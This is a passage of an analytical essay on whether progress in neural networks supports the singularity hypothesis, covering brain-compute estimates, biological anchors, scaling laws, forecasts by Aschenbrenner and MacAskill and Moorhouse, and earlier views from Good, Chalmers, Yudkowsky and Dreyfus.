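Moravec began with the retina, whose job he took to be detecting edges and motion. It delivers about a million detections ten times a second, and a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each one. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

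Both factors are open to doubt. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion; for example, it anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that more fully imitate its output suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the retina alone. The factor of 100,000 comes from comparing sizes, and other comparisons give very different answers. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would lower his estimate to 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that he had used neuron counts in earlier work and arrived at 10¹³.

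Kurzweil assumed 10¹⁶ calculations per second to match the brain in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. Carlsmith put most weight on counting the signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He concluded that, given the right software, it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to do whatever a brain can do, and he thought it less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are estimates of what would be sufficient, and a better design than the brain's might need far less.

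Moravec and Kurzweil turned their numbers into dates by extrapolating the fall in the price of computing. Moravec had predicted that a $10,000 computer would do 10¹³ operations per second by 2020 or 2030. This was too cautious, since Carlsmith's figures show that a chip at about that price could do up to 10¹⁴ by 2020. Kurzweil was too optimistic in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), where he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020, a thousand times what $1,000 bought at that chip's price. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his date of 2045 for the singularity also appears to come largely from extrapolating hardware trends, combined with a guess about how much computation would transform society.

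These misses matter less than the fact that brain-scale hardware, which both men correctly predicted, turned out not to be enough. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer did about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, hundreds of times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but nobody had the software to make it do what a person can. Kurzweil and Moravec both knew that software was a separate problem, and Kurzweil expected people to solve it by reverse-engineering the brain. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he forecast massively parallel computers running biologically inspired models, which people would devise "largely by understanding how the brain works". The parallel computers and the networks did arrive, but engineers got the software by training it on enormous amounts of data.

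### Biological anchors

Training a network takes vastly more computation than running it once. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith at the funder Open Philanthropy, therefore asked in a 2020 draft report when someone could afford to train a human-level system. She started with the computation needed to run a brain and used it to estimate the computation needed to train a network of similar ability. She then projected when falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets would make that training affordable.

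The middle stage is the hard one, and Cotra used several "biological anchors" for it. The lowest is the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to about 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds, or 32 years. The highest is the computation performed over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations by adding up the activity of every nervous system in the history of animal life. In between, she considered networks about as large as a brain and used the observed relation between network size and training data to work out the computation needed to train them. Weighing all the anchors, she arrived at a median date of around 2050 for AI that would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

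GPT-4's training provides a rough test of the lifetime anchor. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, which it released in 2023. That is some twenty times the lifetime figure, yet GPT-4 was not a human-level researcher, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2023. If networks need 100,000 times as much computation as people to learn the same things, the estimate rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁹ operations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold, to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, before they run into limits on power and other resources. These numbers are too rough to support a forecast, but they would put human level just within reach of scaling, and an error of a factor of ten in the wrong direction would put it out of reach. If the evolution anchor were correct, scaling would fall short by a factor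 of about a trillion.

### Scaling laws

The case for step 3 does not depend on brains. Moravec (1998) claimed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves about as fast as the hardware available to researchers. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turned the same observation into a general rule in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, made some progress, and then lost to simpler methods that could exploit growing compute. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

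The chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions, and it contained no neural network. So Sutton's lesson supports neural networks only to the extent that they are the best way to use a lot of compute. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models, the most famous case, are a good example of the lesson, since they learn from text that people wrote and not from their own experience.

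Scaling laws replace Sutton's rule with a formula. They describe a network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. If a language model gives the token (word or piece of a word) that actually comes next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss L is the average over many tokens. A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻ᴸ for the correct token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, chiefly its weights) to 1.5 billion, and fitted the formula

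L = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050.

Here C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. The formula applies when developers choose the best model size for the compute they have.

With one petaflop/s-day of compute, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, so the typical probability of the correct token is about 7.0%. With ten, the loss is 2.37 and the probability about 9.4%. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, cutting it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

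Extrapolation relies on this regularity, but the regularity has been established only over the range where it was measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls scaling laws local empirical models because the slope can differ from one regime to another. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their own formula had to fail eventually, because it lets the loss fall towards zero and text is never perfectly predictable. They also found that their formulas for compute and for data contradicted each other beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance around there. The conjecture looks wrong, since GPT-4's training run used about 240,000 petaflop/s-days and GPT-4 was far more capable than its predecessors.

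Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) contradicted this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers normally reduce it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule regardless of the amount of data, which made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller than the ones Hoffmann and colleagues used.

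To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Their formula for the loss has the form

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor that no model can get below, because of the unpredictability of text itself. The other two terms are the losses due to limited size and limited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted this formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For the two models, their values give:

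| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher's main problem was a shortage of data, while Chinchilla's two terms are nearly equal. Chinchilla's total loss is only about 1% lower, yet it outscored Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Its loss above the floor is about 14% lower, which is probably a better guide to the improvement. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that even a small reduction in the distance from the floor might mean a large gain in quality.

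The amount of compute that further progress seems to require depends heavily on that floor. If developers split their compute optimally, the refitted formula implies that the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.18. Ten times the compute then removes about a third of this loss, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute instead of a million. Both figures can be correct, because the million applies to the whole loss and the 50 only to the part that training can remove. But researchers can't observe the floor directly, and they estimate it in the same fit as the exponents.

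The refit also shows how delicate such fits are. Hoffmann and colleagues had used three methods. The third, as published, implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the other two supported the 20 they gave Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Once corrected, the third method also gives about 20. The practical advice therefore held, but extrapolations from the faulty formula to a computing budget like Chinchilla's had been off by a factor of more than three.

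### From better prediction to intelligence

A lower loss means better prediction of text, but step 5 requires human-level ability. Kaplan and colleagues left open how the two are connected. The scaling hypothesis is one answer. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2020 essay of that name, written after the release of GPT-3, that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated abilities will emerge because those abilities are the easiest way to get the training task right.

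Sutskever has illustrated the reasoning with a detective novel in which, near the end, the detective gathers the suspects and names the murderer. A model that has learned only grammar can predict that a name comes next, but to give the right name a high probability it has to follow the plot. Human text contains the results of a lot of thinking, so on this view a good enough predictor will have to do something equivalent to thinking.

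This explains why prediction could produce intelligence, but the scaling laws are weak evidence that it will. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and that a model learns to give those tokens a probability of 50% instead of 1%. That would be an enormous gain in ability, but it would lower the average loss by only about 0.004, because the loss on each of those tokens would fall by ln 50, or about 3.9. A change that small could easily be lost in the noise of a fitted curve, so a smooth fall in loss is compatible with either rapid progress in reasoning or none.

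The better evidence for the scaling hypothesis is what larger models could do. In 2019, GPT-2 produced grammatical text that made little sense. GPT-4, trained with 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), could answer sophisticated questions about science, law and history. This was a striking success for those who bet on scale in 2020, although models were still far from doing human-level research. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that eighteen months later, the best models outscored experts with doctorates.

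Much of that later improvement came from methods outside the original scaling laws. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model make many attempts at a problem and adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers also began to use more inference compute, the compute used to run a model, by letting models reason at length before answering. At the end of 2024, Sutskever himself told a conference audience that pretraining "as we know it will end", because there is only one internet to supply text for this initial stage of training. A year later he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected research to matter more again.

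The shift preserves step 3 only in a modified form. Performance still improves when developers use more compute, but they now have to find out where to use it, and they can't predict how the next method will scale from the curve for the last one. Reinforcement learning is also easiest where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who saw signs that returns to pretraining were diminishing faster than before, add that the gains from reinforcement learning must eventually slow to the pace at which total compute grows. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share at most a hundredfold.

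### How long can scale keep growing?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for step 4 in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He estimated that physical training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half a power of ten a year, so effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and expected another jump of the same size by about 2027. Together with improvements such as longer reasoning and tool use, he thought this jump might well produce a model that could do the work of an AI researcher, a forecast that he wrote required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

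Aschenbrenner's prediction about longer reasoning came true within months, and his date for the automated researcher has not yet arrived. But the lines on his graph measure compute, and he added the school years as labels himself. Because a child's progress from preschool to high school is familiar, placing models along that sequence makes the next stage look inevitable. The scaling laws do not imply that the next five powers of ten in compute will improve models as much as the last five did.

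MacAskill and Moorhouse use similar figures. They estimate that training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, for a combined gain of about 13-fold a year. Better use of trained models may add another factor of three, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. At 4.5-fold a year, training compute would use up its remaining room for growth, a factor of 10,000, in about six years. They also mention data, chip production and delays inside the hardware as possible obstacles. Step 4 is therefore plausible for the next few years but doubtful after that, unless algorithms can become the main source of progress.

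The trends also depend on one another. Researchers discover better algorithms partly by running experiments on large computers, and investors pay for those computers because the results keep improving. A slowdown in one trend could therefore slow the others. Multiplying the growth rates describes past progress reasonably well, but it gives an optimistic forecast if any of them slows.

### After human level

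MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the trends in neural networks beyond step 5. They define AI research effort as the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. Each year, the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, and the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold. Multiplied together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

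The tenfold figure comes largely from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins, so part of the fall may not be due to efficiency. But MacAskill and Moorhouse give a second reason for the figure: doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance.

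A 25-fold annual increase would make the transition abrupt. If AI contributed 1% as much research as humans do in one year, it would contribute 25% as much the next year and more than six times as much the year after. But, as in Tadepalli's model, extra copies cannot make up for research tasks that AI cannot do at all, so the growth rate supports the argument only if there are other reasons to accept step 5.

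"600 times" is also a poor summary of how much faster AI research effort is growing than human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse get this figure by dividing 2,400% annual growth by 4%. Measured in doublings, the ratio is about 80, because AI effort would double about 4.6 times a year and human effort once every 18 years. The 4% also counts only human researchers, not the better computers and software they get each year, whereas the AI figure includes every gain in efficiency. These points shrink the gap but don't eliminate it.

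Their conclusion holds even if AI progress slows considerably. They estimate that achieving a century's worth of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, and they raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, training compute stops growing just as AI matches human researchers. Algorithmic efficiency then improves 2.5-fold a year and inference compute doubles each year, so AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

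That scenario is less conservative than its name suggests. In it, algorithms improve 10,000-fold over the decade with no growth in training compute, whereas in another of their scenarios they improve only 1,000-fold while training compute keeps growing. Abundant AI researchers might explain the difference, but that would be a form of the feedback the scenario is supposed to exclude. If algorithms improved only 1,000-fold, research effort would still grow a million-fold, well above the 10,000-fold they ask for. With no algorithmic progress, it would grow about a thousandfold, enough for the original target of 600 but not for the one that allows for physical bottlenecks.

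This version of the argument therefore doesn't need step 7. It predicts a century of technological progress in a decade by extending trends in compute and efficiency beyond human level, and this would happen even if AI never sped up the improvement of AI software. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a self-sustaining software feedback loop as a separate possibility and give it roughly even odds. Someone could accept this forecast and all their other claims about neural networks, and still give the strong singularity hypothesis no more than a 50% chance of being true.

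## Does the singularity hypothesis depend on neural networks?

Sceptics sometimes say that belief in the singularity is just enthusiasm for neural networks projected into the future. They could mean that the hypothesis itself depends on neural networks, and would fail if they turned out to be a dead end. They could also mean that neural networks are why people believe it, and that believers might never have taken the idea seriously without ChatGPT. People may well be confident in the hypothesis because of neural networks, even if it could be true without them.

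### The charge of dependence

The Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, once put the chance of human-level AI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. One critic replied that both figures should be close to zero. The critic argues that researchers' confidence comes mainly from breakthroughs in connectionism, which has an intuitive advantage over other approaches because its networks look like the brain. After these networks overtook their rivals around 2012, many people concluded that they only needed to be scaled up. As an example of the overconfidence that followed, the critic cites Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who in 2015 declared fully autonomous driving essentially solved.

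The critic also argues that the successes are misleading. The programming language Python has an exact grammar, with symbolic rules that determine which lines of code are valid. Language models almost never break these rules, although nobody programmed them in. A network can therefore imitate the output of a rule-based system without containing one, and its fluent English may be the same kind of imitation. The difference matters when the rules change. A 2018 proposal gave Python the operator ":=", which assigns a value in the middle of an expression. A programmer can read the new rule and use it at once, but a model trained on older code has no examples to learn from.

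This comparison is not quite fair, because only the programmer gets to read the grammar. A programmer who had seen only old code would not know the new operator either. If the argument is right, it blocks only the inference from better networks to human-level AI. It does not count against other ways of building such AI, and it has no bearing on what would happen afterwards. The critic adds that combining networks with a symbolic system would not be enough either, but gives little reason for this and elsewhere says that a symbolic system is exactly what networks need.

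### Good's neural machine

The history of the idea supports the charge better than the Python argument does. Good, who first argued for an intelligence explosion, thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He spent about two-fifths of his paper on a theory of how such circuitry might think.

Good adapted the theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that the brain works with "cell assemblies". An assembly is a large group of neurons that stay active together for about half a second while keeping other assemblies quiet. It corresponds to a single element of thought, such as a word. Good added subassemblies, which are smaller, more tightly connected groups within an assembly. When the assembly breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. Together with the current assembly and sensory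 input, they determine which assembly becomes active next. Two ideas are associated largely because their assemblies share subassemblies.

Some people can recite hundreds of digits of π, and Good used this to show what subassemblies could do. Suppose the brain has one assembly for each digit. The assembly for 6 alone cannot determine the next digit, because different digits follow 6 at different places in π. But the subassemblies of earlier digits fade at different rates, so the ones still active carry information about which digits came before and how long ago. After 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, the combination of active subassemblies can set off the assembly for 5. Language models also learn to predict from context, but Good's learning rule was much cruder than backpropagation. A connection had a small chance of becoming stronger when it helped to make a neuron fire, and a small chance of becoming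 weaker when it went unused for a while.

Good preferred a network for practical reasons. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, and an ordinary computer would have to work through long lists of associations to find the right word. The brain seems to do this with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. He also expected a network to learn the meanings of words from reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its designers would not have to solve every problem of semantics first.

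Good based these reasons on the brain and the problem of recall, rather than on extrapolation from progress in neural networks, which had hardly any record of progress when he finished his first draft in 1963. He was not certain about the design, and allowed that a machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain and might not have to be so parallel. He also declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. His argument for the intelligence explosion takes up a single paragraph and requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. He forecast that the first such machine would be a neural network, but the argument does not depend on that forecast.

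### Other routes

Vinge mentioned neural networks only in passing. He thought that combining people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest problems in developing a human mind are already solved in humans. He considered the Internet the fastest-moving project of this kind and thought it might bring about the singularity first.

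Intelligence amplification is only a partial alternative to AI, because it might start an intelligence explosion but machine intelligence would have to continue it. The capacity of a biological brain is limited, so Hutter argues that if a person connected to a computer became explosively more intelligent, nearly all the growth would be in the artificial part. Chalmers likewise suspects that enhanced brains with a biological core would be at best the first stage of an explosion.

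Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI is possible, and neither relies on the record of artificial neural networks. One is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The other is that the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to emulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulated brain would literally be a neural network, but its makers would copy the connections from a person instead of training them. Emulation could therefore succeed even if backpropagation had reached its limit.

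But brain emulation alone would not lead to an intelligence explosion, which requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Emulating a brain more accurately only produces a closer copy of the same brain. Chalmers compares this to human reproduction, where better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Faster emulations might do the research that leads to an extendible method, and he thinks machine learning and artificial evolution are both extendible. According to The New Atlantis, he said in a talk that simulated evolution was the most plausible way to get intelligence that amplifies itself.

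The evolutionary argument is good evidence that human-level AI is possible, but not that it is near. Engineers cannot come close to repeating evolution's computation, so they would need enormous shortcuts, and evolution's success doesn't show that they will find them. Chalmers argues only for human-level AI "within centuries". In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

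In his paper, Chalmers rejects extrapolating from the growth of computing power because he thinks the main obstacle is software, and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. At least one critic who heard him speak thought he was extrapolating in this way. Connectionism comes up in his reply to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules but allowed that it might work by connectionist processes. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build machines that use those processes. Here connectionism is a fallback in case symbolic AI fails, and the reply doesn't depend on artificial networks having done anything impressive.

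Hutter lists mind uploading, traditional reasoning programs, agents that learn from experience, artificial evolution and an awakening Internet as possible paths to a singularity. He says that much of his analysis should hold whichever of them succeeds. He also reports an argument from the economist Robin Hanson based only on economic growth. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the industrial revolution. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 280 and then by a factor of 60, and another jump of similar size would reduce it to between three weeks and three months. This argument gives a reason to take sudden acceleration seriously that does not depend on neural networks, but it is weak because it rests on only two earlier jumps, and neither shows that AI would cause the next.

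### Yudkowsky's change of view

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued publicly with Hanson that a self-improving AI could overtake the rest of the world very quickly. That same year he ridiculed the way people promoted neural networks. In his view, they reasoned that symbolic AI had failed to produce real intelligence, so researchers should adopt the opposite approach. He objected that there are countless possible techniques, and that the failure of one is not evidence that any particular alternative will work. He added that neural networks had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years.

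He was at least as critical of symbolic AI, which he thought would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He saw both approaches as small regions in a much larger space of possible designs. His examples of methods that belong to neither included the Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another.

By 2023 his expectations had changed. In a TED talk that year, he said that the companies scaling up today's AI would at some point produce something smarter than humanity. His "wild guess" was that this would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

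His readers disagree about how much of a reversal this was. Some think that in 2008 he was attacking only the marketing of neural networks. Others say he always accepted that they could work, that his main objection was that nobody could understand them well enough to make them safe, and that he was wrong only about how soon they would succeed. His 2008 writing fits neither defence very well. He called himself "no fan of neurons" in the discussion that followed, which goes further than a complaint about marketing. He also described a neural network as in some ways easier to analyse than a symbolic program, because more of the thinking happens inside the computer and less in the head of the person typing in the rules. He did not raise opacity as an objection there. One reader remembers him leaning towards symbolic AI in the mid-2010s, but the memory is uncertain, the Facebook discussion it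 comes from is lost, and such a leaning would be surprising after the remark about the moon.

On any of these readings, Yudkowsky believed in an intelligence explosion when he still expected little from neural networks in the near future, so their progress cannot have been his reason for believing in it. Their progress did change his mind about which machines would start the explosion and, it seems, led him to think that fewer discoveries were still needed.

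### The older extrapolation from hardware

Early believers in the singularity extrapolated mostly from computer hardware. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the habit of extrapolating back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal production. He later predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vinge wrote that the process leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted and that this was "not important", so his forecast didn't depend on any particular machine.

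Fisher and Severini argue that later writers inherited this way of thinking even when they tried to distance themselves from it. Sam Altman wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything". In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, avoided singularity language but still took the exponential growth of hardware as a sign of how technology in general behaves. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and took his dates from surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had already absorbed the singularity idea. They point out that only 31% of the people approached in the more recent survey replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters.

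These figures are a good reason to distrust the surveys, since people who care about human-level AI are more likely to answer questions about it. The figures do not show where the respondents got their opinions. Bostrom's growth model, which relies on Moore's law, is clearer evidence of inheritance. Yudkowsky also began with an argument from hardware trends. According to Chalmers, he predicted in a 1996 essay that the singularity would come by 2021, but later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing that argument.

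Critics of the singularity have also relied on extrapolating curves. Theodore Modis, who has long argued with Kurzweil, holds that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Fisher and Severini report that he fitted such a curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected adoption to level off at about 72%. In the United States, adoption has since passed 90%.

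Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate is more about philosophy and history than about the technology. This fairly describes Vinge's position in 1983, but it fits current forecasts less well. Forecasters now have measurements of the networks, and if a much larger model turned out no better than its predecessor, that would count against their predicted dates, whatever they believed about history.

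### Three roles for progress in neural networks

Progress in neural networks could be evidence that human-level AI is possible, that it will come by a certain date, or that growth will accelerate once it arrives. The table shows what different authors mainly rely on for each claim.

| Author | Human-level AI is possible | When it will come | Growth will then accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The example of the brain | Personal judgement | Machines design better machines |
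| Vinge | Several separate routes | Hardware trends | Superhuman minds drive progress |
| Chalmers | Evolution and brain emulation | Cautious judgement, no trend | The proportionality thesis |
| Hutter | The mind is computable | Moore's law | AI speeds up computer design |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Gains in language models | Growth in compute and better algorithms | Cheaper AI researchers in ever larger numbers |

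The last row is the only one in which neural-network progress supports all three claims. This progress adds little to the claim that human-level AI is possible, because anyone who accepts that the brain is a machine already has an example of a machine with human-level intelligence. It matters most for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and the successes of neural networks since then are the best evidence that researchers have found some of them. Without those successes, there would be little evidence for a forecast of human-level AI within a few years.

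The evidence for acceleration is more indirect. People did most of the research that improved neural networks, so the record mainly shows how fast human researchers can improve AI, not that machines would improve it faster. The falling cost of running a network suggests that there would be many AI systems doing research, but how much their numbers would help depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

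Forecasts that the singularity will come soon therefore largely depend on neural networks, but the hypothesis itself does not. If someone proved that neural networks could never reach human level, the dates that Aschenbrenner and others have drawn from scaling trends would lose their basis. Chalmers would have to lower his odds for 2100, since machine learning is one of the routes he counts on, but his argument that AI+ would lead to AI++ would be just as strong.

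## Do early successes show that a method leads to human-level AI?

People who forecast human-level AI within a few years treat the successes of neural networks so far as steps toward it. Hubert Dreyfus attacked this reasoning for almost fifty years. In a 2012 essay he called it the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had made the same complaint about the AI optimists of the 1960s. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as the claim that, ever since the first work on computer intelligence, researchers have been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress.

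Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared treating early successes as progress towards human-level AI to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer, as *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* concedes. Its mistake is to assume that it can keep climbing. The tallest trees are about 115 metres high and the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so climbing can cover at most 0.00003% of the distance.

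Pointing out a fallacy removes a reason for a belief but doesn't show that the belief is false. Dreyfus went further in 2012 and wrote that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. He also saw excitement about the singularity as a meeting of religion and technology, in which materialists who cannot bear to die hope to become information. That may explain part of the appeal of Kurzweil's version, in which people merge with their machines, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could do AI research.

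An early success is weaker evidence that a method leads to human-level AI if dead ends often have one too. Suppose that one new method in ten can lead to human-level AI, and that every such method has an impressive early success. If 80% of the dead ends also have one, then out of 100 methods, 10 real paths and 72 dead ends will look promising, and a promising method has only a 12% chance of being a real path. If just 5% of the dead ends have one, the chance is 69%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but Dreyfus had some historical support, because dead ends in AI have often looked very promising.

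### What Dreyfus thought of neural networks

Dreyfus is best known for attacking symbolic AI, but he thought better of neural networks. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother argued that symbolic AI was failing because it assumed that every domain has a theory, made of elements and rules that a programmer can write down. Everyday know-how may have no such theory. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may simply learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them. Neural networks also learn from cases, so their designers did not have to assume that a theory exists. The brothers thought that networks had lost out to symbolic AI in the 1960s before anyone had tested them properly. Networks were now getting another chance, though the brothers thought it might be only "a deserved chance to fail".

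Their main doubt was about generalisation. A network has to treat new cases like similar cases it has already seen, but things can be similar in many ways. The series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number is double the last, and with 14 if the gaps grow by two. A network that answers 14 when its designer wanted 16 has still generalised, but by a different rule. Designers can prevent this by restricting the patterns a network can learn. The brothers argued that such a network only displays the intelligence its designer built in for one context, and will not adapt to others. To judge similarity as people do, a network might need the size and structure of a brain, and even a body with human needs and emotions.

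Language models pose a problem for this argument. They have no bodies or needs, and their designers did not specify in advance what would count as a sensible continuation for each kind of text. Yet they seem to have acquired much of the human sense of similarity from the human writing in their training data, though only experiments can show how much.

When critics pointed out that neural networks were bad at solving problems step by step, connectionists replied that networks would manage it in time. The brothers noticed that symbolic researchers had given the same reply about perception in the 1960s, and found it no more convincing from the connectionists. More than thirty years later, the connectionists have turned out to be largely right, since today's language models work through long problems in mathematics and programming.

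### Predictions and outcomes

By 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a symbolic program that could prove theorems in elementary logic. In a 1957 talk, which he and Newell published in 1958, Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Muehlhauser (2016) notes that Simon also predicted in the talk that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years.

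Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, forty years after the prediction that a computer would be world champion within ten. The belief that success at chess would lead to general intelligence was a worse failure. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would reach the core of human intellect. They were wrong, since Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess.

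The perceptron is harder to judge. In 1958 the New York Times reported on a US Navy demonstration of Rosenblatt's invention and called it the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". Perceptrons did almost none of this. Yet neural networks now talk, write and recognise images, and they still work by adding up weighted inputs and adjusting the weights. Whether the perceptron was a first step depends on what counts as the same method. A single layer of adjustable weights was a dead end, and the proof about XOR shows why. But if the method includes any network that learns its connection strengths, the perceptron was the start of something that worked after about sixty years and several later discoveries.

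Self-driving cars are a useful test for the deep-learning period because the forecasts had dates. In 2016 Business Insider expected 10 million of them on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year. Mitchell found in 2021 that none of these predictions had come true. Driverless taxis have since begun to carry passengers in some cities, so the technology was possible, but the forecasters underestimated how long the final stage of development would take.

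Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a better forecast in 2008, before deep learning's first great successes. He expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s. If human level includes all the intellectual work that people do, AI had not passed it by late 2026, but the forecast no longer looks foolish.

Good repeatedly postponed his predicted date for an intelligence explosion. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine in about 24 years, around 1994, give or take ten years.

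### Is the record as bad as it looks?

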